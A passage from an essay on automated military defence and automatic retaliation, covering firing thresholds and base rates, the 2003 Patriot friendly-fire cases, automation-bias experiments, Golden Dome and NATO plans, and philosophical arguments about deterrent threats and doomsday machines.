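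A captain may also want to see whether the first interceptor has missed before firing a second. If that check takes 3 seconds, the first interceptor must launch within about 51 seconds against the slower missile, but within 2 seconds against the faster one. Nobody can read a screen, weigh the evidence and press a button in 2 seconds. Against the faster missile, the captain can either fire two interceptors at once, without the check, or let the machine fire.

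Phalanx has even less time, because its bullets are effective only to about 1.5 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in 5 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second in less than 2. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, ask whether humans can still approve each action when there is so little time, and consider systems whose degree of autonomy varies with the situation. Better sensors could also give the ship more time. If an aircraft overhead spots the faster missile at 100 km, the ship has 111 seconds, more than it had against the slower missile at 25 km. The decision to automate therefore depends partly on what other equipment is bought.

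### When a shot is worth the risk

Speed alone does not justify a shot. A system that fires at a track may kill innocent people, and one that holds fire may let an attack through. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, *Lw* the loss from firing wrongly, and *Lm* the loss from not firing at a real attack. Assume for now that the interceptor never misses. Firing then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *Lw*, because it does harm only if the track is innocent. Holding fire has an expected loss of *p* × *Lm*. Firing has the smaller expected loss when

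*p* > *Lw* / (*Lm* + *Lw*).

If a wrong shot would kill 300 people on an airliner and a missile left alone would kill 200 people in a town, the threshold is 300 / (300 + 200), or 0.6. The system should fire only if the track is more than 60 per cent likely to be hostile.

Real interceptors sometimes miss, which can raise the threshold, so that the system needs stronger evidence before it fires. Suppose an interceptor always hits a large, steady airliner but stops a missile only half the time. Firing at a real attack now saves 100 lives on average, so the threshold rises to 300 / 400, or 0.75.

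The figures for the losses are partly political judgements. Officers who write firing criteria choose these figures, even if nobody writes them down. If a wrong shot also carries a 1 per cent risk of a war that kills 100,000 people, that adds 1,000 expected deaths to *Lw* and raises the threshold from 0.6 to about 0.87. If the incoming missile might carry a nuclear warhead that would kill 100,000 people, *Lm* rises instead and the threshold falls to 0.003, so the system should fire at almost anything suspicious.

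The rule also leaves out waiting. A few more seconds of tracking may show an aircraft turning towards an airport or a missile diving at a ship. Waiting is worthwhile if the crew can still fire afterwards, so the calculation depends on the time available as well as the losses.

### Rare attacks and the choice of mode

The probability *p* depends on both the quality of the classifier and the base rate, which is the share of all tracks that are hostile. A very good classifier might flag 99 per cent of hostile tracks and only 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. In peacetime perhaps 1 track in 10,000 is hostile, so a million tracks would include 100 hostile ones. The classifier would flag 99 of these, along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent tracks. Only about 9 per cent of the roughly 1,100 flagged tracks would be hostile. During a heavy attack, when 1 track in 10 is hostile, about 99 per cent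 of the tracks flagged by the same classifier would be hostile.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Chance that a flagged track is hostile | Fire, if the threshold is 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | No |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | Yes |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | Yes |

Firing is justified only if at least about 1 track in 660 is hostile. A commander who switches the system to automatic is in effect judging that hostile tracks are at least that common. This is the most important human decision in the sequence, because it applies to every track that follows. An operator with fifteen seconds and one screen is badly placed to correct that judgment, because the screen shows a single track and little about how many similar tracks are harmless.

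In the invented coastal shield case, a political crisis made an attack more likely, and the officers raised the alert. But airliners kept flying the same routes, so most tracks over the water were still harmless aircraft. Closing the airspace would have changed the base rate by removing those aircraft, and would probably have protected passengers better than any improvement to the radar.

In peacetime, a flagged track's 9 per cent chance of being hostile is far above the nuclear threshold of 0.3 per cent, so under the rule the system should fire, even though about ten of every eleven shots would hit something innocent. Among nuclear-armed states, some of those shots could start a war. Any government that uses this reasoning has to include that danger in *Lw*, and nobody has good data for estimating it.

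### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 produced almost exactly these conditions. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the British government published in 2004, found faults at most steps of the engagement. The software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for that class were very broad and covered missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have matched the threat from Iraq.

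The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification query, probably because its equipment had failed, and the battery had not loaded all the codes it needed. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had little practice in recognising false alarms. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

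Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). The software displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. Headquarters ordered the battery to make its launchers "ready". The crew did not intend to fire yet, but it had lost track of what its own order to the launchers would do in automatic mode. The system was in that mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready, and the interceptors hit the aircraft.

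Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and went further because units routinely relied on the automatic settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and it called for more operator control. Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in that war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board noted that with so many friendly flights passing so many batteries, even a very unlikely failure would probably happen eventually.

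The fault lay partly in how the army used Patriot. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare this with the navy's use of Aegis. They find a bias towards trusting the system in the army and towards trusting the human in the navy, which they trace to training, doctrine and certification. The navy's approach is also dangerous, because Aegis crews can reject correct information from their system, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did before shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

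### Friendly fire in 2026

A case from 2026 shows that friendly fire does not require an automatic system. On 2 March, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. According to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which were facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. That description suggests a ground battery like those of 2003, but Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired three missiles, one at each aircraft. Kuwaiti forces were on the highest alert and had declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar.

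In the other case, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes Central Command, which attributed the downing to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

Neither explanation covers what the pilots' instruments showed them, so a faulty automated aid may still have played a part. If the account of the Kuwaiti pilot is right, though, a human made much the same mistake as the Patriot crews. They had come to expect attackers and mistook an unexpected track for one. Requiring human approval for each shot doesn't help much if the person relies on the same radar picture and assumption about how common attackers are.

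### Whether supervisors catch the machine's errors

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

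People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Armed forces that give their operators a short course on a new system may therefore bring them to the level of knowledge at which people trust a machine too much.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the members of the public.

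Those percentages understate automation bias because they include rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could wrongly follow it. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. A supervisor who accepted false alarms at the cadets' rate, about one in twelve, would be a useful but imperfect safeguard.

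Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure, which would mean that people distrust good machines far more often than they obey bad ones, probably overstates the distrust. The researchers counted anyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice, and the number of rounds they analysed is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include many people whose first answer already agreed with the machine. They acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

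Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the comparison can't establish that. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were much better at the task to begin with. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public's responses hardly differed.

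An operator on the loop has a harder job than these participants had. In the experiment, everyone had to give an answer before seeing the advice, which made them look at the aircraft for themselves. The operator of an automatic shield sees the machine's conclusion first and can fail by doing nothing, which the experiment did not test. Accuracy can make the job harder, because earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After a thousand correct alerts, an operator has good reason to believe the next one and has had almost no practice in overruling the shield.

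### What officers trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and expected casualties. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

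Officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control between human and machine. Trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest. Predicted civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest number. Officers also trusted AI more for protecting forces than for strikes. This is encouraging for defensive systems, although one that shoots down an airliner does the same harm as a strike.

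According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, the sample of nearly 100 usable responses does not represent the armed forces as a whole. A follow-up with nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities found that they trusted such systems more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a less accurate one if it helped the mission. As those cadets are promoted, the officers who choose the modes may become less cautious.

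*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), a related survey at the same colleges, found that officers supported battlefield AI under machine supervision more than they trusted it. All these surveys measure opinions about imagined technology, so they cannot show how an officer would behave with a missile half a minute away. But they suggest that a commander might switch a system to automatic while doubting that it will work properly.

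### The lives these systems save

The argument for automatic defence is that holding fire can also kill. Gopalaswamy and Dant recount that in January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. The base fired no interceptor, and the attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. That April, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israeli, American and other forces used several defence systems to stop nearly all of them, and nobody in Israel died. The Defense Science Board also counted all nine of the Patriot batteries' missile engagements in 2003 as certain or probable successes.

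It is hard to calculate how many lives a system has saved, because sirens and shelters save lives too. Michael Armstrong, who studies military operations at Brock University, tried to separate these effects in *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel* (2018). He estimated that during the seven-week Gaza war of 2014, Iron Dome stopped between 59 and 75 per cent of threatening rockets and prevented three to six deaths and 120 to 250 injuries. Israeli officials put the interception rate at about 90 per cent. Armstrong's estimate is well below what Iron Dome's reputation suggests, but it still represents a substantial benefit.

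The same numbers help to judge when automation is reasonable. Israel reported about 735 interceptions in that war, so even on Armstrong's higher estimate each one saved fewer than 0.01 lives on average. Counting deaths alone, the firing rule would then require a battery to be more than 99 per cent certain that a target was a rocket if it might instead be an aircraft with a crew of two. Iron Dome can often reach that certainty, because a rocket falls along a predictable curve that no aeroplane follows. The same degree of automation would be much harder to justify for low, slow drones, which look more like other things in the sky.

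### Who sets the mode for Golden Dome

The choice of mode is now a practical problem for the planned Golden Dome shield. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Guetlein announced two stages in September 2026. By 2028, mainly by connecting existing systems, the shield should protect against an attack by a smaller hostile state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second stage, planned for 2035, depends on new technology. Guetlein put the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for the full shield that President Trump had ordered.

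Defense Daily suggests that the 2028 version of Golden Dome could amount to no more than the existing interceptors in Alaska and some additional Patriot and similar batteries. But its designers want to combine these differently, so that any sensor can direct whichever launcher has the best chance of a hit. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests concentrated on software and on new links between sensors and launchers.

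Officials disagree about how much people should do. Guetlein's sliding scale starts from full human approval, but Sherman's *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (2025) reports that Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues for command systems that decide without human input. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, wants an automated network that can respond in milliseconds instead of isolated systems that depend on decisions made at human speed. The army planned to start more cautiously, by defining what operators do at each terminal, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025).

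Speed matters most in orbit. An interceptor there can reach a missile only while the missile's engines are burning, and only if the interceptor's orbit brings it close enough. In a large attack, hundreds of launches might be within reach of several interceptors at once, and Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that people would have no time to decide on each shot. That is a good argument for letting software match interceptors to missiles once an attack has begun, but it doesn't follow that software should also decide whether an attack has begun.

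Software that set its own mode might count the same evidence twice. If a fault made the sensors report fifty launches, the software would register an attack and raise its estimate of the base rate of hostile tracks. It would then use that higher estimate to classify each of the fifty false tracks as almost certainly hostile. An adversary could produce the same effect with decoys. A safer design would require evidence from outside the sensor network before the mode changes, and would give a named person the authority to change it and to change it back.

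Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's Home Front Command as a model. Its sirens can sound within seconds of a radar detection, under rules that people wrote and rehearsed in advance. But a false siren only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, so the threshold for sounding one should be close to zero. An interceptor launched from orbit by mistake could destroy another country's satellite launcher, and a rival might read the launch as an attack. These risks are separate from the wider effect of missile defences on incentives to strike first. Both systems need rules written in advance, but the sirens' success is weak evidence that such rules are enough for interceptors.

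### NATO's automated border zone

In January 2026 several outlets reported that NATO planned a robotic zone along its border with Russia and Belarus. The reports are based on one interview that Brigadier General Thomas Lowin, a German officer at NATO, gave to the newspaper Welt am Sonntag. *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* (Bondarieva and Tyshchenko, 2026) calls the concept the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line and gives a timetable of about two years. Sensors on the ground and in the air would cover several thousand kilometres and share their data with every ally. The aim is to slow or stop an attacker before the main fighting begins.

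Lowin described the plan as less automatic than the headlines suggest. The Geopost's *NATO planifikon zone te automatizuar mbrojtese ne kufijte evropiane me Rusine* quotes him as saying that the decision to open fire "will not be left to machines". In UNN's *Deterring Russia*, he presents the concept as a way to improve existing defence plans and says that work has begun, but that individual allies still have to make their own decisions.

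By May NATO officers were discussing the idea openly. C4ISRNET's *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026) reports that General Chris Gent of the alliance's land command, speaking at a training area in Latvia, described a zone in which machines would face the risk instead of soldiers. Such a zone is compatible with Lowin's assurance, because a machine can hold ground while a person far away decides when it fires.

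The assurance that a human will decide to open fire could mean that a soldier approves each shot, or that a commander switches a whole sector to automatic for the night. In peacetime, most of what crosses a border several thousand kilometres long is harmless, so it makes sense for a person to approve each shot. Drones have already crossed into Latvia and Poland from the direction of Russia, and a large wave of them could leave operators too little time to approve every shot. The allies would then have to decide who may switch a sector to automatic, and whether one country's commander may do so when the drones are heading for another.

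## Automatic retaliation and whether it can be justified

Interceptors protect people by destroying a weapon before it arrives. Automatic retaliation, a counter-strike that follows an attack without anyone deciding at the time to launch it, protects them mainly by deterring the attack. Once the retaliatory missiles launch, deterrence has already failed, and most of the people they kill may have had no part in the attack. A government that builds such a system has to explain why it wants a counter-strike that its own leaders might refuse to order.

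### Why a defender might give up its own choice

Suppose that an attacker would gain *B* from an attack and suffer harm *C* from retaliation, and that it puts the probability of retaliation at *r*. It does better to hold back when

*r* × *C* > *B*.

After a nuclear attack, the surviving leaders might see that a counter-strike would save none of their own people and kill millions elsewhere. An attacker who expects them to reason this way will give *r* a low value, perhaps low enough to make the attack attractive. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party in this position can gain by having fewer options. If the leaders hand the counter-strike to a machine they cannot stop, *r* rises because their later reluctance can no longer prevent retaliation.

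Automating retaliation to make it more certain stops adding deterrence once *r* exceeds *B*/*C*. With *B* = 10 and *C* = 100, any *r* above 0.1 deters. Raising *r* from 0.2 to 1 does not change this attacker's decision, but it makes retaliation five times as likely if an attack comes anyway, for example because a commander launches by mistake. A defender needs near-certain retaliation only against an attacker whose gain is almost as large as the harm. If *B* were 90, *r* would have to exceed 0.9. Nuclear weapons prompted the argument for certain retaliation, but it is weakest for them because they make *C* enormous.

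An attacker might still believe that *r* is close to zero, and the remedy depends on why. Retaliation requires that weapons and a chain of command survive, and that someone is then willing to give the order. If the attacker puts the chance of survival at 0.9 and the chance of willingness at 0.2, *r* is 0.18, which is enough to deter. If a surprise strike could cut the chance of survival to 0.1, *r* falls to 0.02, which is too low. The defender can fix this by hiding missiles in submarines, while still leaving the decision to retaliate to people.

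### Launch on warning

Launch on warning raises *r* in another way, by letting a government fire all its missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so a government that waits for the first explosions may have few left to fire.

A ballistic missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take fifteen or less. Satellites detect the hot exhaust within about a minute. Officers then spend several minutes comparing the satellite data with radar data and connecting the president to a conference call. Crews need a few more minutes to check an order and carry it out, and their missiles must be clear of the silos before the warheads arrive. The president may have about ten minutes to decide if the strike comes from Russia, and almost none if it comes from a nearby submarine. Ronald Reagan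 complained in his memoirs, *An American Life* (1990), of having six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

Under launch on warning, a person still gives the order, so the retaliation is not automatic. But the president has only the sensors' evidence and hardly any time to question it, much like the operator of the invented coastal shield. Launch on warning is also riskier in one respect than a machine that waits for explosions, because early-warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening.

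### Perimeter and the people in the bunker

The best-known real approximation to a doomsday machine is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, described it publicly in 1993. David Hoffman gave a fuller account in *The Dead Hand* (2009), based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could destroy Moscow before anyone there could order a reply. Designers considered a fully automatic system, but the one that entered service in 1985 included human operators.

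On Hoffman's account, the leadership first had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Sensors then monitored for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether it could still reach the military command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles, though nobody can know whether they would have done so.

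Perimeter therefore did more to ensure that an order to retaliate would survive an attack than to automate the decision to give it. Yarynich also thought it made a mistaken war less likely. He told Nicholas Thompson, for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Wired, 2009), that it would restrain leaders who might otherwise fire too early. A leader with an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that a reply would follow if the attack was real. This is a serious argument for delaying retaliation rather than launching on warning, but it doesn't show that retaliation has to be automated, because a submarine fleet can also assure a reply.

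The Soviet government did not announce Perimeter. A secret system cannot raise the attacker's estimate of *r*, so Perimeter could hardly deter the United States, though it could calm Soviet leaders. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service.

### The American proposal of 2019

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in the online journal War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. They concluded that the United States might need an artificial intelligence system to detect an attack and direct American forces according to decisions made beforehand.

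Luke O'Brien replied in the same journal that the United States should not pursue a Dead Hand. That September, General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, publicly rejected the idea and said nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use the technology. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use them.

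Lowther and McGiffin are right that shorter warning makes it less likely that an order gets out. But this matters mainly if the president must fire before the warheads land. American missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, and their crews can wait for hours. An attacker would have to be almost sure that none of them would ever receive or obey an order. The proposal would add little to *r*, and it would expose the country to a machine's mistakes about an event for which nobody has any real data.

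### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Philosophers have mostly examined a purer case, in which a threat prevents a terrible attack but would be wrong to carry out. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) calls this a special deterrent situation and sets four conditions for it. First, the defender probably has to intend a response that would harm innocent people in order to prevent a very harmful and unjust attack. Second, this intention would very likely prevent the attack. Third, the response would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. Fourth, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the response. Bluffing would not work, because the attacker would probably find out.

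Kavka's first paradox is that a defender in a special deterrent situation may be right to intend an act that the defender knows would be wrong. This conflicts with most people's belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. If I plan to kill my neighbour the next time he insults me, the plan is wrong even if he never does. Ordinary intentions matter chiefly because they lead to acts, but a deterrent intention also influences the attacker, and if it works, the intended act never happens. Kavka assumes that when a disaster is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected result, provided that this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

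A further paradox is that a good and rational leader cannot form the intention to retaliate. Such a leader sees conclusive reasons against retaliating, and a rational person cannot simply decide to ignore them later. The leader might therefore have a duty to become a worse person, for example through re-education that replaces concern for innocent people with a taste for revenge. Yet people ordinarily think that deliberately corrupting one's own character is about the worst thing one can do to it.

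Kavka notes that a defender can pass retaliation to a vengeful person, an automatic device or a corrupted future self. The device seems to avoid the moral problem, because the leader can stay good and never has to intend to launch the retaliation personally. Dworkin (1985) observes in *Nuclear Intentions* that forming an intention commits a person to future action and to certain beliefs. Installing a machine requires no commitment to later action, because the owner has nothing left to do.

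According to McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence is that it involves a conditional intention to use the weapons immorally. McMahan rejects this objection but holds that there are other strong ones. Automation gives a reason to agree with the rejection, because if the intention were the whole problem, replacing the officers with a timer would make nuclear deterrence acceptable, even though the people in the target city would be in just as much danger.

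The paradoxes also depend on who would suffer. If a device harmed only the attacker, in proportion to the attack, there might be no conclusive reason against retaliating with it, and the leader could intend to do so without difficulty. Kavka's defender faces the paradoxes because the missiles would kill civilians.

### Lewis on what retaliators can know

David Lewis accepts Kavka's first conclusion. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (Lewis, 1984), he argues that forming the intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He sees no need for a single verdict on the officers who stand ready to retaliate, since they may be benefactors of their country and also be prepared to commit a massacre.

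He lists automatic retaliation among the ways to deter without forming the intention, along with bluffing, fear of uncontrolled rage, and uncertainty about what would happen. The paradox does not arise when one of these is available, but automatic retaliation may still do harm. Lewis objects that a nuclear counter-strike would be "almost entirely off target", because it would mostly kill people whom the attacking government rules through fear.

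Lewis allowed that vengeance against a democracy would be less misdirected, since citizens who support a government accept some responsibility for what it does. He made an exception for infants, but the exception should be much wider. Many citizens vote against their government, and others vote without knowing what it has authorised, as American voters did in 1964 when Johnson denied that his commanders had authority to use nuclear weapons. Bearing some responsibility for a government's policy also falls far short of making a person liable to be killed for it.

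In the most important part of his essay, Lewis argued that real nuclear policy was not paradoxical. After a nuclear attack, a president would not know how many of his own people were alive, how many weapons the enemy had left, or whether a limited reply might stop the war. Retaliation might be useless, or it might save what remained of the country. Officers who intended to fire only if it was right, and only as much as was right, would intend nothing wrong. Lewis thought this would still provide ample deterrence, because no attacker could count on their restraint.

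This defence works only if people make the decision, because an automatic device fires whether or not firing could still do any good. Lewis considered officers who intended to retaliate even when it could do no good, and concluded that they would be "a danger to mankind" and that the country should remove them from their posts at once. His judgement seems to apply equally to a machine set up to do the same thing.

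### Whether a rational threat makes retaliation rational

David Gauthier rejected Lewis's view that it can be rational to threaten retaliation but irrational to carry it out. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) sets out Gauthier's 1984 argument. Gauthier held that it is rational to adopt the policy that best serves one's aims, so it is rational to adopt a sincere policy of retaliation if it makes an attack unlikely enough. Because one cannot rationally intend an irrational act, he concluded that if the policy is rational, retaliating under it is rational too, even though by then it only adds to the harm.

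The obvious reply is that before the attack the policy offered a good chance of peace at a small risk of retaliation, but now it offers only more deaths. MacIntosh discusses the critic Mark Vorobej, who used Gauthier's reasoning against him. If we should always act on the best policy, then retaliating after an attack is irrational, because the best policy at that point is restraint. A defender who can foresee this cannot rationally intend to retaliate in the first place.

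MacIntosh then asks whether Gauthier could mean a reflex that nobody can switch off, like a doomsday machine in the defender's head. Building such a reflex could be rational, just as it can be rational to install a device that one hopes will never fire. Brams and Kilgour similarly think that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees that the defender will carry out the threat. But MacIntosh points out that a defender who chose the reflex before the attack makes no decision afterwards, so the reflex cannot show, as Gauthier wanted, that deciding to retaliate is rational. If the defender could reconsider just after the attack, restraint would be the right choice under Gauthier's own rule.

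Kavka's toxin puzzle shows the difference. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink. It's hard to form the intention, because by morning you'll have no reason to drink. But if the scholar paid you to lie strapped to a couch, with a tube and a timer that would release the toxin at eight o'clock, you would have good reason to accept. So you can arrange for something that you can't straightforwardly intend to do. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) uses the same couch example to argue that it would be simpler, and just as rational, to make up your mind and drink.

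Gauthier also changed the test in that paper, allowing a person to carry out a commitment only if doing so left them better off than if they had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes, because a million dollars outweighs a day's illness. Carrying out a failed threat normally does not, because the defender has already suffered the attack and retaliating leaves the defender still worse off. Gauthier wrote that if this account was correct, his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken. He then considered policies of making threats, which might do better than single threats. Someone who makes many small threats can accept an occasional failure for the sake of the successes, but a country that has suffered a full nuclear attack is unlikely to have later successes that make up for it.

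MacIntosh's own solution is for the defender to change what they want. Before an attack, a leader who wants to minimise harm can best do so by coming to prefer retaliation above everything else if an attack occurs. Retaliating afterwards is then rational, because it follows from the leader's new preferences. MacIntosh offers this as an account of rationality and leaves the moral case for another paper. It would be alarming as an account of morality, because sincerely wanting to kill the people in the target city does not justify killing them.

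These arguments about rationality hardly distinguish between the two kinds of device, because a threat can serve the defender's aims no matter who suffers when it fails. Judging whether a rational threat is also permissible requires considering the people it would harm.

### A device that strikes only the wrongdoer

Larry Alexander argues for automatic penalties in *The Doomsday Machine* (Alexander, 1980). He imagines a satellite that detects every crime and reads the criminal's state of mind. It disintegrates anyone who knowingly breaks a just law without excuse, even by overstaying at a parking meter. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it once it has detected a crime.

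Alexander asks why most readers would call the death penalty for pickpockets excessive but would not object to a castle moat that could drown a burglar who cannot swim. The owner need not drain the moat just because the burglar has announced that he is coming. Making the penalty uncertain or delaying it by a year does not seem to change anything important. Alexander concludes that a penalty meant to prevent wrongdoing need not be proportionate to it if the person harmed had no right to do the act and had fair notice of the danger, and so took a bad but fair gamble by going ahead.

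Alexander accepts startling results, including that a sheriff could set an automatic machine gun on a courthouse roof to clear five hundred sunbathers off the lawn, as long as they had five minutes' warning. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, takes this as a sign that the reasoning justifies far too much. If a warning were enough, people could make almost any penalty permissible by announcing it. The moat is also appealing partly because it is a barrier, whereas the gun protects the lawn only by killing people already on it.

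*The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (Quinn, 1985) uses automatic devices to defend ordinary punishment. Warren Quinn argues that the right of self-protection gives us a right to threaten wrongdoers, and that the right to punish follows from the right to threaten. He imagines machines that identify and punish offenders without further human choice. If we may set up such machines to protect ourselves, he thinks, we may also set up a morally equivalent system in which people carry out the penalties.

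Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, doubts the equivalence because whoever installs a machine foresees that it may harm someone, whereas a judge who sends an offender to prison intends the harm. Finkelstein objects that the machine combines two decisions, so its owner needs to justify only the choice to install it, and can do so by pointing to the crimes it will prevent. A person deciding whether to carry out a threat that failed to deter can no longer use that justification, which is the difficulty Quinn set out to solve.

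Quinn also held that it would be wrong to punish an aggressor solely to deter other people, since this uses the aggressor as a means. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on Punishment and Using Persons as Means*, replies that the right of self-protection Quinn relies on permits such punishment, and that officials may carry it out on behalf of others. This would give a defender a further reason to carry out a threat that failed to deter, since other potential attackers may be watching. But Otsuka defends punishing an aggressor, and the argument gives no reason to punish the aggressor's neighbours as a warning to other countries.

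Farrell (1990), in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, gives the most convincing account of why a selective device could be permissible. The account starts from the self-defence principle that if someone's wrongful conduct forces you to choose between harming them and being harmed yourself, justice allows you to harm them, within rough limits of proportion. Someone who sets up an automatic device makes a similar choice in advance. The device lowers the chance that innocent people will be attacked but raises the chance that anyone who attacks them will be harmed, and attackers can avoid that harm by not attacking.

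Farrell then explains that installing an irrevocable device is one act that needs justifying, whereas someone who makes an ordinary threat may have to justify a second act, carrying it out, if the threat fails. For example, one of two people on a desert island threatens to kill the other if he attacks. The other attacks anyway but fails. He then has a complete change of heart, and it is certain that he will never attack anyone again. Farrell thinks the defender was right to make the threat but that self-protection no longer gives any reason to carry it out, though a machine would still kill the reformed attacker.

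Farrell still thinks it could have been right to install the machine if nothing else would have prevented the attack. That seems correct for a device that never makes a mistake and harms only people who knowingly attack. This condition is strict, and it leaves room for regret about the man on the island.

### People who threatened no one

A nuclear device cannot meet that condition. Its missiles would kill children, political prisoners and foreign visitors, and fallout could kill people in countries that were not involved. Alexander's conditions rule out killing these people, just as Farrell's do. They have done nothing to trigger the penalty, and a warning is useless to people who cannot prevent the initial attack. Under a secret system such as Perimeter, even the attacking government would have had no fair notice.

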